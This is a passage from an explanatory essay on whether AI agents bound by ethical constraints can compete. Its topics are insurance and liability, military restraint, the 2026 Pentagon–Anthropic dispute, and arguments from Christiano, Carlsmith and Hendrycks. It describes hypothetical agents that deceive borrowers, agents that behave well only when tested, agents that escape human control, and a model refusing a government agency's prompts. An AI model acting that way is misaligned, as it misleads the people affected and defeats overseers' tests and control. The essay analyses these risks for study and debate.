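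Many policies exclude harm the client caused on purpose. If Birch's manager wrote "hide the total", the insurer could refuse to pay. If he wrote only "get more signatures" and the agent decided on its own to hide the total, it is less clear whether the insurer could refuse. The law firm Stewarts argues in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that policyholders should start from the position that intent is a state of the human mind, so an agent's autonomous conduct isn't the client's intentional wrongdoing. But the firm expects the outcome of disputes to depend partly on how people instructed and supervised the system.

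If courts accept that position, a manager who gives vague instructions is better protected from liability than one who spells out the misconduct. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people also cheated most when they gave vague instructions. An insurer could reduce the problem by requiring explicit prohibitions and refusing claims from clients who left them out.

Another clause determines whether thousands of an agent's actions count as one event or many. Suppose Birch's agent misleads 1,000 borrowers, each loses $2,000, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible per event. If this counts as one event, the insurer pays $1.99 million. If it counts as 1,000 events, the insurer pays nothing, because every loss is below the deductible.

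### Can insurers regulate better than governments?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can be better than governments at making people careful. Insurers collect detailed information about risk, and after selling a policy they gain from every accident they prevent. According to the condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, insurers use this information to give discounts for precautions, inspect workplaces, teach clients how to avoid accidents, fund safety research and write building codes. Car owners who install Lojack, a device for tracking stolen cars, often get a 20% discount. There is some direct evidence that basing workers' compensation premiums on a firm's own record has made workplaces safer.

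Insurers can save on inspections by checking a client's answers only after a claim, and cancelling the policy if they were false. With 1,000 clients, half like Alder and half like Birch, the insurer would investigate about 25 a year. If Birch falsely declares a constraint, it saves $60,000 in premiums but risks having to pay the $2 million itself, which costs it $80,000 on average if the insurer always discovers the lie. Lying saves Birch money on average if the insurer discovers it less than 75% of the time. The small broker gains from lying even if the insurer always discovers it, because it saves $60,000 and risks an average of only $20,000. If the insurer cancels the broker's policy, the broker's victims lose the insurance money too.

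Critics reply that most of these measures only undo damage that insurance itself causes. Suppose an uninsured lender has a 2% yearly chance of causing serious harm. Once insured, it becomes careless and the chance rises to 4%. The insurer's checks then cut that by more than a third, to 2.5%, which is still higher than the 2% without insurance.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that both outcomes occur and examines what determines which one does. He finds that insurance has less potential to reduce small risks and product accidents, because market forces already encourage care there, and the most potential to reduce catastrophic risks that customers' choices do little to prevent. His analysis therefore gives little reason to expect insurers to protect borrowers from small hidden fees. He proposes requiring leading AI developers to carry cover from a single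 specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and would not let a developer meet the requirement solely through its own insurance company. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

Cyber insurance offers evidence both for and against relying on insurers to improve safety. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, standard practice. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) cite the same industry as a warning in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. According to CSIS's summary of their research, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

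Both accounts can be right. An insurer can easily check whether a firm uses login codes or a car has a Lojack, but not whether a firm's staff are careful. An ethical constraint falls between these cases, since an insurer can easily find the instruction but can't easily tell how it affects the agent.

Insurers compete in much the same way as Alder and Birch. An insurer that requires audits may lose clients to one that doesn't. The lax insurer should eventually lose money, because it attracts the riskiest clients. But if it has 25 clients like Birch, it has a 36% chance of going a year without a claim, and other insurers may copy it in the meantime.

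Shared models also weaken the link between premiums and conduct. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders, each with a 1% annual chance of a $2 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays an average of $20 million a year and very rarely more than $40 million. If all the lenders use one model with a 1% annual chance of a flaw that affects them all, the average is the same, but the insurer could lose $2 billion at once. Alder's instructions don't reduce that risk, so Alder gets no discount on the part of the premium that covers it.

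### Wrongs that don't reach the premium

Few people go to court over a small loss, even when many others have suffered the same one. Suppose Birch hides a $250 fee from 8,000 borrowers, for a total harm of $2 million. If one borrower in a hundred claims her money back, Birch pays $20,000. The passenger who sued Air Canada won only 812 Canadian dollars, and most people in his position would probably have given up. Class actions can combine small claims, but many American consumer contracts require customers to bring disputes individually, before a private arbitrator.

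**Harm that victims can't prove.** An investor who buys a loan based on a false income may never learn of the lie. If the borrower also lost her job, the investor would struggle to show whether the lie or the job loss caused the default. Birch also gains from not keeping records of what its agent said, unless courts or insurers penalize missing records.

If a court would accept "$127 a month" as a fair answer, the borrower has no claim, so the insurer has no liability risk to price, however good its data. Liability can lower the cost of Alder's constraint only where the law already treats Birch's conduct as wrong.

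**Losses too large to insure.** OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS, while Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Developers like these can survive losses far above their insurance, but not every loss they might cause. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets once it is bad enough to bankrupt the company. The article proposes punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. To deter a developer, courts would have to impose these damages after smaller accidents that show the same danger, while the developer can still pay.

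CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses, similar to the ones for nuclear accidents and terrorism. This would let private insurers cover smaller losses without risking bankruptcy. But unless developers pay for the backstop according to the risks they take, it would also spare them the cost of their most dangerous choices.

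## Whether restraint in military and intelligence AI is a disadvantage

Armies face little pressure from lawsuits or insurance premiums, because civilians abroad can rarely sue the state that bombed them and no insurer prices the risk of losing a war. When a government considers limits on its military AI, it therefore thinks mostly about how they would affect its chances against an enemy.

Opponents of limits on military AI argue that a military that accepts them decides more slowly and gives up useful targets and data. They add that its AI systems may refuse a lawful order at a critical moment, and that its rivals may accept no limits. Supporters answer that restraint makes the systems more reliable, reduces errors, keeps allies and civilians cooperative, and gives the enemy a reason to hold back too.

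### What the law of war already requires

The law of war applies whether a person or a machine picks the target. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A principal therefore has no right to order an AI agent to help bomb a school full of children, and an agent that refuses is not withholding anything the principal was entitled to.

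A rule that a person must approve every strike goes further. No treaty specifically requires it, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Even legally required limits can put a state at a disadvantage against one that ignores them, because governments seldom prosecute their own forces.

### Speed, data and refused orders

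Requiring human approval is most disadvantageous when there are only seconds to act. Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second. The missile will hit in about 67 seconds. If the crew needs 40 seconds to identify it and 20 to intercept it, an officer has about 7 seconds to approve the shot. Navies deal with this by letting an officer switch defensive guns to automatic in advance. When a strike on a building is planned a day ahead, a twenty-minute review is almost no disadvantage.

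Acting quickly also causes mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which classify threats automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Much of the speed AI offers comes from preparing decisions that people can still make themselves. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven, an American system that combines battlefield data, could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, even though people still approved the targets.

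When an army reviews the targets its AI system proposes, it loses some valid ones. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 targets, and 50 of them are civilians. A reviewer catches 40 of the 50 but also wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 valid targets (2%). Whether this puts the army at a disadvantage depends on how the 40 avoided strikes on civilians would have affected its war effort.

The data that an intelligence agency forgoes may be less useful than it seems. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 250 million adults are planning attacks, and an AI that monitors everyone flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of other people. It would flag about 251,000 people, of whom about one in 250 is a plotter. Investigators who could check 5,000 of them would find about 20 plotters. But AI agents could check the rest cheaply, so mass surveillance is becoming more useful as well as more intrusive.

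The effect of refused orders is harder to assess. Commanders can plan around a limit they know about, such as a drone's range. An unexpected refusal during an operation is worse, and a model trained on general principles may be harder to predict than one whose contract forbids two uses. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this difference in 2026.

### How the Pentagon dropped Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance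 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI could combine them into a profile of each person in a city.

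On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, and said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

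Officially, the Pentagon didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. WFMD quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits didn't block any operation it had planned, and the dispute was about who decides how the military may use AI.

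Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, described a way the limits could slow an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Few commanders would want to do that during a battle. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

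Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use.

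### Who took over, and on what terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break. Its published terms allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Pentagon could loosen this limit by changing its policy, whereas it would have needed Anthropic's consent to loosen Anthropic's limits. OpenAI later said it had added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

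In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so other suppliers must accept similar terms. Anthropic's refusal may have prevented little, since those suppliers could take over the work it refused.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

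Lin gave little credit to the claim that Claude was dangerous. After delivering a model to the Pentagon, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on the contract. The government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work.

On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law at issue covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training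 it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

The majority accepted the argument about refused orders, noting that Claude's restrictions had more than once kept it from doing tasks that government users requested. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". He reasoned that Anthropic could use training to enforce its contractual limits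 on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

A commercial model's refusal at a health agency is weak evidence about how a specially adapted military model behaves in combat. But the majority had to decide only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Showing that is much easier than showing that Claude would have failed.

The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same history. Lin reasoned that Anthropic's public criticism must have led to the designation, because its restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that Katsas concluded the refusal of the contract term must have led to it, because Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment. A supplier that kept the same limits quietly might have escaped the designation if Lin is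 right, but would have faced the same risk if Katsas is.

Henderson thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that contractors would now have to accept a secretary's demands or risk the label. The majority's reading could also affect the law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use, because a developer who trains a model to refuse illegal orders manipulates it in the same sense. A secretary would still have to find that the model posed a national-security risk.

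Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

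### A customer's choice and a war's outcome

In this dispute, the state was a customer that turned away a supplier because of its restraint. The designation moved military work away from Anthropic and showed its competitors that they could face similar consequences if they refused.

Nobody compared how the military performed with and without the two limits, so this isn't evidence that restraint loses wars. The little that is known suggests Claude was useful with those limits in place. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. It also quotes Michael's complaint in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, but the California order describes much narrower limits.

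Thayer (2026), who supported the Pentagon in court, makes a better argument for it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thinks a supplier's control over lawful uses hampers operations by creating uncertainty, and his point doesn't depend on whether Claude ever refused an order in battle. A general who isn't sure a system will work may have to buy a second one or avoid relying on the first. But he would also have to prepare for failure if he used an unreliable model in an autonomous weapon, and unreliability was Amodei's objection to that use.

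Anthropic could also still raise money from investors after losing its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. It went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same decision.

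### What happened when armies held back less

Most evidence on whether restraint harms a war effort predates modern AI. In Vietnam, American commanders used a computer to help decide where to bomb. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, 2018) describes how the computer combined answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded the score to a letter grade. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were graded less secure and received more bombs than nearly identical hamlets just above it, so comparing the two groups is close to a randomized experiment.

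The bombing backfired. Going from no strikes to the average number raised the probability that a Viet Cong guerrilla squad was present by 27 percentage points. The average probability across hamlets was 38%. The same increase in strikes made attacks on local forces, officials or civilians 9 points more likely. These attacks lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely. An AI targeting system could repeat this cycle if its users treat the violence that follows a strike as proof that the strike was needed.

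Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The Army commanded one side and relied on overwhelming firepower, while the Marines commanded the other and put more effort into local security and public services. Hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer attacks, and their residents had better opinions of the Americans. This comparison is less certain, because the two forces also differed in ways other than restraint.

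Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, studied Iraq from 2004 to 2009, week by week and district by district. When the American-led coalition killed civilians, insurgent attacks rose afterwards. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks fell. Their explanation is that civilians who are angry with one side stop helping it or tell the other side where its fighters are. The effect varied with local politics, as attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni areas, where insurgents had the most support, and did not rise after the coalition killed civilians in mixed areas.

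Jason Lyall (2009) found the opposite in Chechnya. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* compared villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it didn't. The soldiers often fired at random, so the shelling was not simply a response to local attacks. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in shelled villages relative to the others. Shelling that caused more deaths and destruction didn't provoke more attacks either.

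The three results can all be right, because terror may suppress attacks where civilians have nobody safer to turn to but drive people to the enemy where they have a choice. Lyall compared the 90 days before and after each shelling, so he could have missed a slower reaction. But his result rules out any general law that cruelty backfires.

All three studies concern insurgencies, in which civilians decide whom to inform on. In a naval battle between two states, few civilians are present and neither side needs their support, so restraint may bring much less benefit. The studies also compare places within one war, so they can't show which side's conduct decided the war's outcome.

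### AI targeting in recent wars

The most detailed account of AI targeting in Gaza comes from Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check each target independently.

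If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list were there by mistake. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list took about 206 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 3,080 hours, which ten officers working eight hours a day could have finished in 39 days. The war lasted far longer than that, so more careful checks would have been only a small disadvantage, unless the targets were about to move.

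Accuracy also depends on conditions. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that American soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer systems are probably better, but an army that relies on a machine's average accuracy may overestimate how well it works in bad weather.

In Ukraine, AI has helped drones reach their targets after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 study for CSIS that this raised the share of successful attacks from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, destroying 100 targets takes about 667 drones without machine guidance and 133 with it. A ban on machine guidance would therefore mean using about five times as many drones, but a rule that a person must choose the target would not, because the pilot has usually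 chosen it before the link fails.

American forces have also used AI in the Iran war. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says that humans make the final decisions. None of these accounts measures the advantages or disadvantages of human control. They show that armies claim to keep humans in control, but that this control can last only 20 seconds in practice.

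### Rivals, allies and a treaty

A state may keep a limit because its enemy does. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow compared how the two sides in twentieth-century wars between states behaved on matters such as prisoners, poison gas and the bombing of cities. When one side broke the rules, the other usually did too, and the link was stronger if both had ratified the relevant treaty. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians. This doesn't prove that one side's restraint causes the other's, since an especially bitter war may make both sides cruel.

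Morrow attributes the difference to leaders' central control of poison gas, whereas any soldier can mistreat a civilian without orders. AI agents that follow instructions precisely might make it easier for leaders to control conduct too. But an enemy can't see those instructions, and a drone that waits for a person's approval today can attack without it after a software change tonight. Neither side can therefore easily verify that the other is holding back.

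Countries easily abandon limits that their rivals don't share. Russia never joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. None had lost a war by going without mines, so they were copying Russia out of fear.

Allies can also put pressure on a country to show restraint. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false. If the report was true, the United States lost data because of the strikes that no AI could replace. The reported objection was about legality, though, and there is less reason to think that allies reward restraint beyond what the law requires.

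No treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. Their expert group was due to propose the elements of an agreement by the convention's review conference in November 2026. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. If Russia stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, Ukraine and its neighbours would have the same reason to leave it as the five countries had to leave the ban on mines.

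### Which limits look costly

The evidence supports different answers for different limits.

| Limit | Likely military cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot at an incoming missile | High | There may be only seconds to act |
| No machine guidance after jamming | High | Far more drones miss |
| A person checks each target of a planned strike | Low | Hours are available, and the checks prevent errors |
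| Fewer strikes that endanger civilians in an insurgency | Often none, and possibly a gain | Vietnam and Iraq, though Chechnya points the other way |
| No mass surveillance of a state's own citizens | Low against a foreign army, unknown against spies and terrorists | Most of the people flagged are innocent, but AI makes checking them cheaper |
| No weapons that choose their own targets | Unknown | It depends on jamming and on what rivals build |
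| Refusing orders that are clearly illegal | Low if refusals are predictable, unknown otherwise | Commanders can plan around limits they know about |

The limit on weapons that choose their own targets is the hardest to judge, because the disadvantage it creates could change quickly. If jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone only in the last kilometre, the pilot can pick the target first. If it cuts the link 50 kilometres out, a drone that needs a person to choose its target can attack only what the pilot selected before launch, such as a bridge, while a rival's drone can search for vehicles that have moved since. Armies could measure the difference in exercises by flying the same drone under both rules and counting the military vehicles and civilian cars it hits.

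## Whether restrained principals can keep up in the long run

A military exercise can measure how much a limit on drones weakens an army this year, but not how much it would weaken one once AI agents also design the drones, run the factories and plan the campaigns. Much of what slows competition today comes from people. Managers stick to habits, firms grow only as fast as they can hire, and some employees refuse orders or accept lower pay to work for an honest employer. If AI does most of the work, these constraints will mostly disappear.

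Growth may also speed up. If AI made all lenders, restrained and unrestrained, grow ten times as fast, the gap between their growth rates would also be ten times as large, and the restrained group would fall from 90% of the market to half in about 11 years instead of 110.

### Copying the winner and spending the gains later

One hopeful answer comes from the strategy-stealing argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If she did, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy himself, since an extra mark never hurts him.

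*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to AI. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, and an AI with goals nobody wants controls the other 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. On average each group should do as well as the AI, so people should keep about 99% of the resources. They don't need to know yet what they want, as long as the influence they gain can be used for any purpose later.

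Restrained principals can keep up in the long run if the same strategies are open to everyone. If an AI that wants only to make paperclips competes with a philanthropist who wants to cure diseases, both need money, factories and protection from thieves. The philanthropist can copy everything the AI does until she starts spending her resources on cures.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption can fail, starting with alignment. People who can't get an AI to pursue their goals can't match a rival that has an AI thinking for it. Even if all AI agents obey, ten problems remain. For example, an AI could threaten to kill people, and they may have no equally frightening threat to make in return. People may also care less about the distant future than the AI does, and so spend resources that it would save. In the discussion that followed, he added that people might hand their resources to an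 AI whose goals they had misjudged.

One reader objected that an obedient AI inherits its principal's mistakes. If Alder's managers don't understand a rival's complicated funding scheme, they may forbid their agent to copy it. Christiano replied that principals can give much broader instructions, such as making money and keeping them in control of it. But Alder would have to drop its ethical constraint to give instructions that broad.

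### Whether competition will stop shaping values

If strategy stealing worked perfectly, competition would no longer favour some values over others, and whatever values people started with could last indefinitely. Hard-working people may outdo pleasure-seekers today, but a pleasure-seeker with enough self-control could work just as hard and enjoy the proceeds later.

The usual reply is that the plan takes a long time, and the principal's values have to survive until the end. Suppose Alder replaces its agent every month, and each replacement has a 99% chance of keeping to the ethical constraint. The chance that the constraint survives 100 replacements is only 37%. More careful testing might raise the figure for each replacement to 99.9%, which would raise the chance of surviving all 100 to 90%.

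But testing takes time, and the faster models improve, the further a delay puts a lender behind. If better models raise a lender's output by 20% a year, testing each one for a month leaves Alder about 1.5% behind Birch. If they raise output tenfold every year, the same month leaves it about 17% behind. Birch must also check that its new agents obey, but it has no ethical constraint to check. A rival that would accept successors with any goals, as long as they are powerful, can skip even more tests. Some colonies became very influential after breaking away from the countries that founded them, but only a founder who didn't need their loyalty would count that as a success.

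People who expect decoupling answer that software can copy a goal exactly, while parents and founders can't. But the text of Alder's instruction only partly determines what its agent does, and today's models don't store their goals in a separate part that developers can transfer unchanged.

Continued competition still isn't certain, and one proponent of the reply claims only that it is at least 30% likely. It would also harm values that aren't good. The paperclip-making AI has to ensure that its successors care about paperclips, so a rival with no fixed purpose could outgrow it too.

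### Values that can't wait

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he thinks that people will eventually be uncompetitive at almost all kinds of work, but that human values needn't lose out as a result. A parent can hire a guard to protect her children without being good at fighting herself. Similarly, AI could do the work while people decide, based on their values, what the work is for.

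He then distinguishes two disadvantages of good values. The first, the usual concern of alignment research, is that it may be hard to make an AI pursue them at all. The second, which Alder faces, is that what they require can be a handicap even if the AI pursues them perfectly.

Carlsmith also distinguishes contests that leave everyone worse off from contests that one side is glad to have. Two states in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to make a deal. The two lenders had a similar reason, since both would have earned more if neither had misled borrowers. But a rival that cares only about growing and consuming as fast as possible may not want to stop. In his example, such a rival burns up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else, even for making paperclips, wouldn't do the same.

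Carlsmith gives several other reasons why good values might lose. The table illustrates them with lenders and armies.

| Source of the disadvantage | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden means | Alder won't mislead applicants, and Birch will |
| Harm done along the way | An army might win sooner by starving a city |
| Something fragile to protect | A state has to keep its people alive, while an army of machines may have nobody to protect |
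| Concern about successors | Alder tests each new agent for a month |
| A less persuasive message | "$7,868 in all" wins fewer signatures than "$127 a month" |
| Time spent reflecting | A rival that never asks whether its plan is wrong can act sooner |

Some of these values are easier to postpone than others. Suppose Alder's owners care only that borrowers end up no worse off. Alder could charge a borrower the $250 fee without mentioning it, invest the money at 12% a year, and refund her with 5% annual interest ten years later. It would have $776, pay back $407 and keep $369. But if the owners object to deceiving her at all, a refund doesn't meet their objection. Postponing also fails if the $250 would have paid for medicine she needed that year.

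An ethical constraint therefore forbids its holder to copy certain strategies. Birch can copy everything Alder does, including candour if it turns out to be profitable, but Alder can copy only some of what Birch does. Whenever restraint has a net cost, the most profitable strategy is one that Alder has ruled out.

Patience doesn't remove this disadvantage. Frugality let Alder outgrow a free-spending Birch, but Alder's owners can save at most everything they earn, and a growth-only rival can do the same. If both spend nothing on themselves, Alder might grow by 9% a year and its rival by 12%. Lenders like Alder would then fall from 90% of the market to half in about 73 years.

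Carlsmith admits that he chose the most threatening rival he could think of, and real competition may never produce one like it. Which competitor wins also depends on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but not on land. He isn't certain that a world of agents that care only about growth would be worthless, because building spaceships takes intelligence, and consciousness might come with it. But he doesn't find the success of free societies very reassuring, because it has lasted only about a century and they have competed against few alternatives.

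### Selection among AI agents

A growth-only rival could emerge without anyone designing it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that ordinary business decisions could push AI in that direction. He starts from three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation.** Firms adapt agents to their own needs and give them different limits. One agent's instructions might include "don't break the law", and another's "don't get caught breaking the law".
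- **Retention.** New agents resemble earlier ones. Developers copy and modify old agents, train new ones to imitate them, or at least reuse the same data and methods.
- **Differences in fitness.** Some kinds of agent spread faster than others because more firms adopt, copy or keep them.

AI agents could easily meet all three conditions. Web browsers already do. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which gave up Internet Explorer and built its next browser on the same base as Google's Chrome. Agents could change much faster than browsers, especially once they design their own successors and a generation lasts minutes instead of years.

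But the conditions show only that selection will occur, not which traits it will favour. Hendrycks expects agents with weaker limits to do better because they have more options. An agent that can break the law may rarely do so, but it gains whenever doing so is profitable and nobody notices. This argument holds if other people can't tell which options an agent has. If they can, having fewer options may be an advantage, as it was for the firm whose payment agent couldn't approve a bribe.

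He also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Later systems learned for themselves and played better, but their designers understood them less well. Developers gave up a safety property to improve performance, but this doesn't show whether they will also give up honesty, which customers can value more directly than readable code.

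One objection is that people choose which agents to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and regulators can choose too. Suppose firms copy unconstrained agents twice as often as constrained ones. If inspectors remove more than half of the unconstrained copies in every round, constrained agents spread instead. The three conditions don't rule this out, and Hendrycks himself accepts that enough coordination could stop the process.

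He answers that the people who choose are also competing. If some developers build well-behaved agents, others will build more profitable ones, and firms will stop checking agents that seem to work. Tests can also reward the wrong thing. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted afterwards, and an agent could similarly learn to behave well only when tested. Even a perfectly obedient agent could do this if Birch told it to be candid whenever it suspected an inspection.

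Part of his argument concerns agents that stop obeying people altogether and spread at their expense. Ethical conduct could disappear long before that, because an agent that does exactly what Birch wants will spread if Birch makes money, even if the agent has no desire to survive.

### When competition produces cooperation

In December 2025, at a workshop in San Diego on the world after human-level AI, Beren Millidge argued that people are kind and cooperative because they evolved under harsh competition. A group whose members help one another can beat any number of isolated individuals. Affection holds the group together, and anger makes its members punish cheats. Moral rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are, on this account, shortcuts that spare people from calculating each time whether stealing would benefit them.

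He also doubts that competition leads to a single ruthless winner. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet many kinds survive. When one species becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, so its advantage shrinks. The mix of lenders was stable for a similar reason, since hiding the total became less profitable as more lenders did it.

Repeated dealings are central to Millidge's case. Suppose two agents play the earlier game repeatedly. In each round they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5. After being cheated once, an agent never cooperates again. If there is a 90% chance of another round each time, steady cooperation earns an average of 30 points and cheating from the start earns 14. If the chance is only 10%, cooperation earns 3.3 and cheating 5.1. AI agents could remember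 a betrayal for decades and might inspect one another's internal workings, so Millidge thinks they may cooperate far more than people do.

According to Millidge, though, values like ours develop only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, and ways to communicate and remember past conduct. Cheating has to be preventable, but it also has to be possible, because agents that can't lie don't need a moral rule against lying. Agents must also have limited computing power, because one that could work out the best time to betray each partner wouldn't need a rule against betrayal, though it might calculate that betrayal is never worthwhile.

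Equal power may be the hardest condition to meet. Rivals can band together to restrain an agent that is stronger than any one of them, but only while it is weaker than all of them combined. Agents that cooperate very closely might also merge into one enormous mind, with no rivals left to restrain it.

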